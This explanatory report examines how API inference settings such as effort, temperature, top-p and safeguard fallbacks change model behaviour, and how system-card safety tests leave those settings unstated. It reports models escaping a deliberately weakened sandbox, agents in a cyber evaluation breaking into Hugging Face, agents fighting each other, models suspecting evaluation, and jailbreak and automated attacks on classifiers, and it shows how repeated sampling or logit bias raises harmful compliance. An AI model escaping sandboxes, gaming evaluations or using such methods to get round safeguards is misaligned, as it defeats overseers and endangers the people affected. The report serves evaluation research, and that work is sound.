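# User-selectable inference settings in AI APIs and the settings used in safety tests

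## How inference settings shape what a model does

An AI provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic usually sells access to its large language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. Along with the text, each request includes values that set which model to run, how much it should reason before it answers, and how long the output can be. All of these values except the choice of model are inference settings. Inference means running a trained model, and inference settings change the output without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training produced).

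Providers also test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, mostly before release. Each test uses particular values for the settings, but customers can choose other values within the provider's limits. A test result may not hold at those other values, and the easiest way to see why is to follow a single request through the system.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user sends GPT-6.2 Astra the question "What is the capital of France?", an example from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, with reasoning effort set to low. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes the whole sequence and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability would be on "Paris", with a little on "the" or "located". Software then draws one token according to those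 probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches its limit.

Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities the model uses to sample each token. One unusual token early on can change everything after it, so two runs of the same prompt can end in different answers. A customer who dislikes the first answer can run the prompt again to try for a different one.

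Most of the early tokens a reasoning model generates are usually reasoning tokens, text in which the model breaks down the problem and tries out approaches. OpenAI says a response can contain anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Its API does not return this text, but customers pay for it at the output rate and can request a summary. Anthropic's Claude models work in much the same way. In a sample bill in *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, reasoning used 312 of 348 output tokens, leaving about 36 for the answer. Newer models also reason between tool calls. For example, a model may reason, run a web search, reason about the results, and then answer.

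A model's reasoning and answer count toward the same token limit. If the model reaches the limit while still reasoning, the customer pays but gets no visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out with its reasoning models. A tester who sets the limit too low will record failures on tasks that the model could have finished.

A model may decline a request in its own words because of its training, but providers also run classifiers, separate programs that sort requests and outputs into allowed and disallowed. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a classifier can stop a request before any output or in the middle of an answer. The customer then receives a normal response with "refusal" as its stop reason and, in most cases, a category such as "cyber" or "bio". The customer can also have the API retry the request on another model. When Claude Fable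 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, blocks a request, the replacement answer comes from Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and from Claude Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). So a customer can request one model and get text from an older one with different abilities and safeguards. If the request allows a fallback, Anthropic may also send later turns of that conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour.

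### Who sets which control

Customers set some of these controls in the request itself, and the main one is effort. In the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic lists five effort levels and a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per request, and tells customers to omit temperature because some values return an error. OpenAI also offers a pro mode, which does more model work on a request before returning one answer. Customers can combine it with any effort level the model supports.

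When a request omits a setting, the model's default applies. Fable 5.2 defaults to high effort and the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a customer who moves a program from Opus to Fable without setting effort gets the next level up. Anthropic warns that the request still succeeds and that the only signs of the change are different cost, latency and results.

Other controls are set in the customer's own program, not in any single request. The program determines how many times to send the same prompt, which answers to keep, and how long an agent runs. An agent is a model that works in a loop. Each time it calls a tool, the program sends the result back in a new request, along with everything that came before. The token limit is a hard cap on each request, but Anthropic notes that it does not cap the whole loop. With a limit of 10,000 tokens per request, a loop of 200 requests can generate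 two million tokens.

The provider controls the rest. It hides the reasoning text, runs the classifiers, and chooses which values the API accepts. For Fable 5.2, the API rejects requests to switch reasoning off or to use prefill, where the customer writes the opening words of the reply for the model to continue. These choices can also differ between customers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it to organisations that pass a verification programme.

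Sorting the settings by who controls them is useful, but their effects overlap. The effort setting, for example, changes more than reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort*, a documentation page on somewhat older models, describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and explains that it affects all of the output, including how many tool calls the model makes. At the two highest effort levels in a coding product, Anthropic observed Fable 5.2 starting subagents (further model runs under its direction) to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks. Raising effort there can therefore increase the number of model runs as well as their length.

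Prompt text can also affect whether a model reasons. A line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually keeps Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but in Anthropic's testing it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. On supported models, OpenAI lets customers change effort in the middle of a conversation, but the effort field in the response still shows the value from the original request, so a conversation that moved from low to high is still recorded as "low". Anyone reconstructing the conditions of a test from logs would therefore need the whole conversation history.

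### System cards and testing before release

The main public record of safety testing is the system card, in which a developer reports the tests and safeguards of a model it releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a set of pre-deployment evaluations", beginning with those required by the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's counterpart to that policy is its Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A card can cover more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, describes them as two configurations of one model. Cards also change after publication. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer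 intends), so it added a note to the Astra card on September 22 and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

Three outside groups also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which measures what AI agents can do. But the tested version may differ from the released one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi quotes the card's statement that METR had an early version which "was stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model". Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution when the aim is an upper estimate of ability in AI research, but its effect on measurements of behaviour is much less clear.

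### Test configurations and untested settings

An evaluation's test configuration is the full set of inference settings, tools, token limits and safeguards under which it ran. An untested setting is a value, or a combination of values, that users can select but that no reported safety test covered. The definition is limited to reported tests because a developer may well have run others that it did not publish, and outsiders cannot count those.

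A hypothetical example shows why a test result applies to a model only at the settings tested. Suppose a model at medium effort has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. A developer who tries the task once at medium has a 98% chance of seeing a failure and accurately reporting it. The developer then sells access to the model with the same weights, five effort levels and no limit on repeated attempts. A customer who makes 100 attempts at medium has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. If max effort raises the chance per attempt to 5%, the customer needs only about 40 attempts to reach the same 87%.

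The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the customer can recognise a success among the failures. Attempts at real tasks often aren't independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge lacks it every time. Recognising a success is easy for a program that either runs or doesn't, but hard for a laboratory protocol. Both assumptions tend to overstate the attacker's chances, so the 87% is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

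The top setting isn't always the strongest, so developers can't run everything there and treat the result as an upper limit. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, from max to high. Anthropic also warns that max effort can lead Opus 4.7 to overthink some less demanding tasks. Testers therefore have to try several levels to find the strongest, and may have to do so again for each kind of task. Testing five effort levels in each of two modes already makes ten cases, and varying the tools or the number of attempts adds more.

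Providers already treat ordinary performance as dependent on inference settings. Anthropic advises customers moving to Fable 5.2 to rerun their own evaluations across the effort levels. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the cheaper Sol within half a point of Astra on a coding benchmark, with the qualifier "both at max". Omitting that qualifier would change the claim, and a safety result needs to state its settings just as much.

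### Three questions a test can ask

The worst-case configuration depends on whether a test measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well the safeguards around it hold. These can change independently from one model to the next. According to the passages of OpenAI's card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models are the company's most capable yet for cybersecurity and score about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. OpenAI also found that their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) had fallen in testing, and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response.

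When testers measure a model's ability, they want the most favourable conditions a determined user could arrange, including the effort level at which the model does best, many attempts, a large token budget and good tools. Bringing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. It normally includes switching off safeguards, because otherwise a blocked request would count as a failure and the score would partly reflect how strict the classifier is. For example, in Anthropic's test of finding known software flaws, Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled. A high score under such conditions shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a better configuration might have raised the score.

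Tendencies have no such obvious worst-case setting. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything outside it. Most of the tasks could only be solved by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. More effort could raise or lower these rates, because longer reasoning gives a model more room both to find a way out and to notice that it is off limits. Only measurements at several effort levels can show which effect is stronger. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, so it wouldn't be surprising if a different effort level reversed their order, but the drop from 39% is far too large to dismiss that way.

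How often people use a setting also matters when assessing a model's tendencies. A rare fault at the default effort level, which applies whenever a customer doesn't specify one, may do more total harm than a common fault at a level that hardly anyone selects. Another difficulty is one that no choice of settings obviously removes. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

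A test of safeguards should assume that the attacker chooses the settings. The worst case is whichever permitted combination lets a harmful request through. The safeguards have to run exactly as they do for customers, which is the reverse of what a test of ability needs. Repeated attempts matter a lot because an attacker needs only one success. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those in the biology category, even when they produce no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It does not charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output, and says this is because it bills only for categories where it measures few false alarms.

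Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer safeguard blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across its own products. This helps customers with legitimate work, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier became more precise or more permissive. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, a claim that has to be tested by attacking them at the settings an attacker would choose.

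## The settings that developers and outside testers report

To judge whether a safety result holds at a given setting, a customer has to know the settings used in the test. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allows a close check because its more than 300 pages cover benchmarks, dangerous capabilities, refusals and alignment for a single set of weights. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reasons partly by comparison, noting that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Conclusions based on this comparison therefore also depend on the settings at which Anthropic tested Fable 5.

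### Benchmarks and safety tests in the same card

Anthropic normally runs Mythos 5 on capability benchmarks at max effort, with default settings for temperature and top_p (which limits the tokens the model can draw), and averages the results over five trials. The context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, never exceeds one million tokens. Anthropic uses different settings for some benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 ran at high effort and scored 88%.

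This configuration appears in a caption under the summary of capability scores, about 250 pages into the card. It probably applies only to the benchmarks, because the safety tests use from one to about thirty attempts per task. However, the caption applies it to "all Mythos 5 results" unless otherwise noted, which could be read as including the safety tests.

The table compares two benchmarks with sixteen safety tests from the same card. "Not stated" means that neither the test's description nor the introduction to its group of tests gives a value.

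| Test | Effort | Sampling | Attempts | Token limit | Model version | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (coding benchmark) | Max | Default | 5, averaged | Context up to 1M | Mythos 5 | Off |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding benchmark) | High | Default | 5, averaged | Context up to 1M | Mythos 5 | Off |
| Speeding up the training of a small model | Not stated | Not stated | About 30, averaged | Not stated | Mythos 5 | Off |
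| Virology and DNA-screening tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Earlier version, refusals removed | Off |
| RNA sequence design | Not stated | Not stated | 8 | 1M | Mythos 5 | Off |
| Virus shell prediction | Not stated | Not stated | 8 per condition | 2M | Mythos 5 | Off |
| ExploitBench (attacks on a browser engine) | Not stated | Not stated | 5 per flaw | Not stated (300 turns) | Mythos 5 | Off |
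| OSS-Fuzz (finding unknown flaws) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mythos 5 | Off |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | Not stated | Not stated | 1 | Not stated | Mythos 5 | Off |
| Firefox 147 exploits | Not stated | Not stated | 5 per crash category | Not stated | Mythos 5 | Off |
| UK AISI's simulated networks | Not stated | Not stated | 10 on one network | Not stated | Early checkpoints | Off |
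| METR's software tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Pre-release snapshot | Not stated |
| Automated attack on cyber safeguards | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated (400 turns) | Fable 5 | On |
| Harmful requests, single turn | Not stated (reasoning on) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Off; on |
| Harmful conversations, several turns | Not stated (reasoning on) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Off; on |
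| Malicious use of a coding agent | Not stated | Not stated | 10 per prompt | Not stated | Mythos 5 | Off |
| Malicious computer use | Not stated (reasoning on) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Mythos 5 | Off |
| Influence campaigns | Not stated | Not stated | 9 per scenario | Not stated | Refusals reduced | Off |

Effort and sampling are missing for all sixteen safety tests, the token limit for fourteen, and the number of attempts for seven. Anthropic always gives the model version, and for every test except METR's it makes clear whether safeguards were running. In total, 54 of the 96 entries for safety tests read "not stated", compared with none of the twelve for the benchmarks. The count doesn't include the card's alignment assessment or its tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

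An unstated value may still have been sensible. Anthropic may well have run all of these tests at max effort, but a reader can't tell, even if they know reasoning was on, because reasoning can be on at low effort as well as at max. A reader also can't infer much about tokens from a limit on turns, because the number of tokens allowed per turn can change. On one computer-use benchmark, Anthropic raised it from 16,000 to 128,000.

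The benchmark descriptions are far more detailed than those of the safety tests. For Terminal-Bench, Anthropic says it changed the harness (the software that connects the model to the task) because the old one timed out 2.7 times as often at the second-highest effort level. It also states how much memory the machines were allotted. For three coding benchmarks, it plots scores at several effort levels, but the chapters on biology, cyber, refusals and malicious agents have no such plots. Benchmarks probably get more detail because their scores appear next to other companies' scores, where a missing setting would draw complaints, while safety results mostly appear next to those of the developer's own earlier models.

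One of the biology tests shows how an unstated effort level could matter. In two long virology tasks, the model plans how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, and Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable. The model scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other. Anthropic attributes the lower score to short answers that skip small steps that earn marks. A higher effort level might have lengthened the answers and raised that score to 0.80. This mattered little here because Anthropic already treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It would matter much more for a model whose classification depended on the score.

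Unrecorded test conditions can also change a result. In the training test, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs had used whichever processor the virtual machine was assigned. When Anthropic reran the test on one fixed processor, Opus 4.7's speed-up rose from 34.77 times to 50.67 times, while Opus 4.5's barely changed.

The details of a test may also be in another document. For the virology tests, Anthropic refers readers to its earlier cards. Those cards can describe the task, but readers have to assume that the settings stayed the same. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card for each model, including its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on known limitations. Google covers severe risks in separate reports, such as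 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). That report's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

### Models with refusals removed

A model trained to refuse harmful requests is hard to test for harmful abilities. Developers therefore also test a version, not sold to customers, that lacks some or all of this training. Anthropic calls this version "helpful-only". Its scores estimate what a user could get from the released model if the refusals failed.

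Anthropic's influence-campaign test shows the difference this makes. The model gets simulated social media tools and an order to run a covert campaign, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran each scenario three times at each of three levels of resistance from the simulated platform and scored the runs against 70 criteria. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the criteria in the voting scenario and 46.8% in the division scenario. The fully trained version refused almost from the first turn, so testing it alone would have given a score near zero without measuring the underlying ability.

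Testing a different version adds uncertainty about how well it represents the product. The helpful-only model in the biology tests was an earlier one. Anthropic expected its dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to those of the final Mythos 5 but did not compare the two directly. Anthropic also noticed that the model still tended to refuse, or to perform below its ability, on a small fraction of biology tasks, but thinks this didn't change its conclusions. It used the final model for the RNA and virus-shell tests because those tasks don't prompt refusals.

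Some of the most informative biology tests had no fixed protocol for the model. The company Frontier Design ran an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than any specialist team, and expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic calls this the strongest signal from any single test that Mythos 5 might substitute for rare expertise in developing new weapons, although it concluded that the model remains below that threshold.

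People in such an exercise can rephrase questions, try again and discard bad answers, so they do some of the searching over configurations that an automated test leaves out. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes expertise in both the science and the model, and often several rounds. However, nobody can repeat the exercise exactly, and six teams is a small sample.

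### Safeguards on, off and in between

The choice between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 decides whether a test includes the classifiers. Anthropic switched them off to measure cyber ability, because testing Fable 5 would mostly have shown what Opus 4.8 can do. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench with Fable 5's safeguards on, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. They did so after 27 turns on average, so many runs had already involved a good deal of work.

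A benchmark score can combine the work of two models. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, about four points below Mythos 5. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety refusal occurred and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. A customer whose work never triggers a safety classifier should expect performance closer to Mythos 5's.

The system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation, had a much larger effect in one of the mental health tests. Anthropic had a simulated user hold conversations about suicide and self-harm, and graded whether the model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations through the API with no system prompt, and in 96% with the prompt that Anthropic uses in its own chat application. The margins of error are wide (14 and 6 points), but smaller than the 38-point difference. API customers write their own system prompts, so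 a company that builds a chat service on Fable 5 and writes nothing about self-harm is closer to the 58% case. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. It also warns that the results are a snapshot from early June, because it updates prompts and classifiers separately from the model.

Some access arrangements fall between having all safeguards on and having them all off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, teams whose legitimate work runs into the safeguards can apply for adjusted ones through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, then extend them for defensive work through its Daybreak Blue programme. A test with all safeguards off gives an upper estimate of the model's ability for customers with partial safeguards. Neither that test nor one with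 all safeguards on can show how well the partial safeguards work.

Testing without safeguards has risks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After later testing, OpenAI said it believed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. A developer that removes safeguards to get a cleaner measurement therefore needs a better sandbox to compensate.

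### What an average can hide

A benchmark score should predict how well a model will do on many similar tasks. Any single run has some random error, and averaging five independent runs cuts it by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of five. A customer who runs thousands of tasks will get results close to the average, so the average is the right figure to publish.

Safety often depends on rare failures. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in 2% of runs of a certain task. Five trials would miss the fault about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Even if one trial caught it, the average over several hundred tasks would barely change. But a company that ran the task 1,000 times a day would lose files about 20 times a day.

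An average refusal rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 61 malicious requests in its coding product, ran each one ten times, and reported a refusal rate of 90.25%. The model therefore complied in about 60 of 610 runs. If six requests always worked and the rest never did, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating a refused request. If every request worked about one time in ten, at least one of ten tries would succeed about 64% of the time. The published rate is consistent with both cases, and a count of failures for each request would distinguish them.

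In the computer-use test, Mythos 5 refused 85.71% of 112 harmful tasks. That is exactly 96 out of 112, which suggests that Anthropic ran each task once. A single run can't show whether the model always refuses a task or only usually does.

Averaging results across settings causes a similar problem. In its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic reports one combined figure for models that can run with or without reasoning, such as Opus 4.8. A combined refusal rate of 95% could mean 95% in both modes, or 99% with reasoning and 91% without. Customers pick one mode, so the combined figure may not match the refusal rate they get.

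In tests of dangerous ability, the average may not show how well the best run did, and that run may be the one an attacker keeps. In the RNA task, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences and then tries to design new ones that score higher. Anthropic compared the model's average score over eight attempts with the scores of 57 human participants. On design, Mythos 5's average passed the first threshold, the 75th percentile of the human scores, but not the second, the best human score. One of the eight attempts did beat the best human score, but it would help only an attacker who could pick it out from the other seven.

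Opus 4.8 is an even clearer case. Its average on the training speed-up test was 32.64-fold, well below that of the older Opus 4.7. Anthropic found in the transcripts that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of further improvement, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so the average understated what Opus 4.8 can do, though it accurately reflected how the model tends to work.

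Some of the card's tests avoid these problems. For example, the security company Gray Swan measured prompt-injection attacks after one, ten and a hundred attempts. However, the automated behavioural audit, a main part of the alignment assessment, averages scores over about 2,880 investigations per model. On a scale that goes up to ten, one extreme case would move that average by less than 0.004. Anthropic finds some rare events in other ways, such as monitoring internal use, which picked up at least one "multiagent turf war" in which parallel agents used aggressive tactics against each other while working on maths problems.

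Larger samples help, particularly if they come from real work. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier Sol. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably appear a few times in a sample of that size. However, OpenAI's staff may use Codex differently from its customers.

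Monitoring after release avoids that difficulty because it covers whatever settings customers choose. OpenAI checks for signs of misalignment in all external use of Astra that involves tools. But it also reports that Astra's monitorability, roughly how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour, is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What outside testers had access to

Outside testers work with the versions and time that a developer gives them. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic says its external evaluators may test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Anthropic then uses their results in its risk assessments and launch decisions.

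The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the cyber ability of early checkpoints of Mythos 5 on simulated networks, where the model has to chain together several attacks to reach a goal. Mythos 5 succeeded in six of ten attempts on an imitation company network. It did not complete a harder network with some basic defences, or a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI adds that higher token limits would probably have improved the results, so the tests may understate the model's ability. They may also overstate it, because the networks had no active defenders and were therefore easier than many real targets.

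METR had API access to a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5, background information on earlier models, and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its ability, but the model did too well for METR to establish one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably can't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on Anthropic's information and the trend across earlier models, and said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer to be more confident. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has no separate section in the card.

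The method of attack made a large difference in tests of safeguards. Anthropic gave the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to UK AISI and to a partner it doesn't name. The partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. UK AISI developed its own jailbreak for single requests within a few hours. After about two more days, UK AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The partner's result is good evidence that old jailbreaks no longer work, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who is prepared to develop a new one.

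Gray Swan's jailbreak contest had many more attempts but restricted participants more. The public part drew about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. Only two jailbreaks worked, each on a single task. A private part on Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Participants could write the system prompt but had no API access, so unlike ordinary API customers, they couldn't automate their attacks much or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

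Anthropic's own automated attacker had fewer of these restrictions. It could rewind or restart the conversation and run the target model for up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7 with their default safeguards. Of the card's safeguard tests, this one is probably the closest to what an API customer determined to bypass the safeguards could do. Anthropic, however, considers some of the tasks too simple and too close to legitimate work for the 5% to indicate a serious weakness.

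Testers can also have options that customers lack. UK AISI gave Mythos 5 partly completed tasks in which the earlier steps were already aimed at compromising research, and the model continued them more often than previous models had. Anthropic doesn't consider this actively dangerous, because the model had not chosen those earlier steps. That is less reassuring if a customer, or another AI agent working on the same task, could put the model in the same position.

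## Temperature and other controls on token choice

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't give the sampling values for any of the sixteen safety tests compared above. Customers mostly can't set the temperature on the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a test at the default value usually covers what the provider sells through its own API. The omission would have been a serious gap a few years ago, when customers could set the temperature of almost any model they paid for. Sampling is still random at the default value, though, so a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on another.

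### How temperature works

For every token in its vocabulary, a model computes a score, or logit. Software then converts the scores into probabilities with this formula, where T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is the probability of drawing it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. As T approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software handles that setting by always picking the highest-scoring token.

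Suppose a model receives a harmful request and has only two possible continuations, one that starts a refusal and one that starts to comply. The refusal scores 4 points higher. The probability of compliance is then 1/(1 + exp(4/T)):

| Temperature | Refusal | Compliance | Compliance, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 1 run in 3,000 |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 1 run in 56 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1 run in 8 |

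The weights and scores are the same in every row, but the chance of at least one compliant answer in 20 runs is under 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 92% at a temperature of 2.

A higher temperature can raise or lower the refusal rate. If the model mistook the request for a harmless one and compliance scored 4 points higher than refusal, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would increase the refusal rate from 1.8% to 11.9%. If the two scores were equal, the refusal rate would be 50% at any temperature above 0. The average refusal rate can therefore stay almost flat across temperatures while the rates for individual prompts move in opposite directions.

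A real answer contains many tokens. A refusal can open with "I", "Sorry" or "Unfortunately", but "I" can also open a helpful reply, and a model can start to help and then stop. With a reasoning model, the software also draws every reasoning token at random before the answer begins. The probability of a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. The overall chance of compliance is the sum of these products over every answer that complies. There are far too many such answers to list, so testers estimate the chance by running the prompt many times.

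The example also leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 unsuitable tokens each score 16 points below the refusal. At a temperature of 1, they share about 1% of the probability. At 2, they share about 97%, and the output becomes gibberish almost immediately. An attacker needs a usable answer, so raising the temperature past some point hurts the attacker too.

### Top-p, top-k, seeds and token scores

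Top-k and top-p both exclude the long tail of unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p. In an example from older documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A top-p of 0.5 keeps A and B and excludes C. The same documentation gives defaults of 40 for top-k and 0.95 for top-p.

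Discarding the least likely tokens can remove a rare behaviour completely. In the refusal example at a temperature of 1, refusal has 98.2% of the probability, so a top-p of 0.95 discards compliance and lowers its chance from 1.8% to zero. The result also depends on whether temperature or top-p is applied first. Many open-source programs apply temperature first. At a temperature of 2, this lowers refusal to 88.1%, so compliance stays in the pool with a probability of 11.9%. Firebase describes applying temperature last. In that order, top-p acts on the original 98.2% and removes compliance whatever the temperature. Two testers who both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.95" could therefore measure compliance rates of 11.9% and zero.

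A seed fixes the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. It does not change the tokens' probabilities, so no seed is safer than another in general. But a model may refuse a particular prompt under one seed and comply under another.

Log probabilities are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens. With them, testers need far fewer runs. In the example, a single request would return a value of about −4.0 for compliance, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. Estimating that probability from repeated runs, with a standard error of half a percentage point, would take about 700 runs. The reduction is smaller with a reasoning model because the value depends on the reasoning in that particular run.

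Logit bias adds a number to the score of a chosen token before sampling. Customers have mostly used it to ban or encourage particular words. In the example, adding 4 to the compliance score would make the two continuations equally likely. Frequency and presence penalties similarly lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text.

Structured outputs are one control of this kind that customers still have. The customer supplies a schema, and at each step the software rules out tokens that would break the required format. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists the feature as supported across the GPT-6 family, and Anthropic supports it on Fable 5.2 except for organisations that manage their own encryption keys. Ordinary refusals are free text, which may not fit the schema, so a refusal rate from a chat test may not hold for a product that requires strict JSON. A related control forces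 the model to call a tool, which rules out a plain-text answer. Anthropic's Fable 5 supports it, but Fable 5.2 returns an error for such requests.

### What providers allow now

Customers of OpenAI's GPT-6 family can set temperature and top-p or request log probabilities only when the effort level is "none", which turns reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that level, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so these controls are never available on those two models. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol and Luna can also call tools through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface, so a customer can still run a tool-using agent at a temperature of their choice.

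The restriction is older than GPT-6. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user compiled a table of models from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5.2. According to the table, reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when reasoning effort is "none", which was the default. Another user had started the thread because they couldn't find an official list.

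Anthropic has rejected non-default values for temperature, top-p and top-k since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. According to Anthropic, such values also return an error on Opus 5. Its Python library no longer defines these fields as of version 1.0, so a program that sets them fails before it sends a request. Most of its other libraries still accept the fields, so the programmer learns of the problem only when the API returns an error.

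Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on 21 July 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to its change log. On those two models, the API accepts requests that set these parameters but ignores the values. Google announced that future model generations would return an error instead. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that custom frequency and presence penalties already cause an error.

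Google Cloud tells customers to remove all of these parameters for Gemini 4 Argon, which has been generally available since 13 October 2026. Some evidence conflicts with this, because the database company Neon lists temperature as supported for Argon on one route through its own gateway. The July announcement covers every later Gemini release, which should include the Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon versions of Gemini 4 listed in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November.

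| Models | Temperature and top-p | Result of a custom value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Never available | Unsupported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Available with reasoning off | Unsupported with reasoning on |
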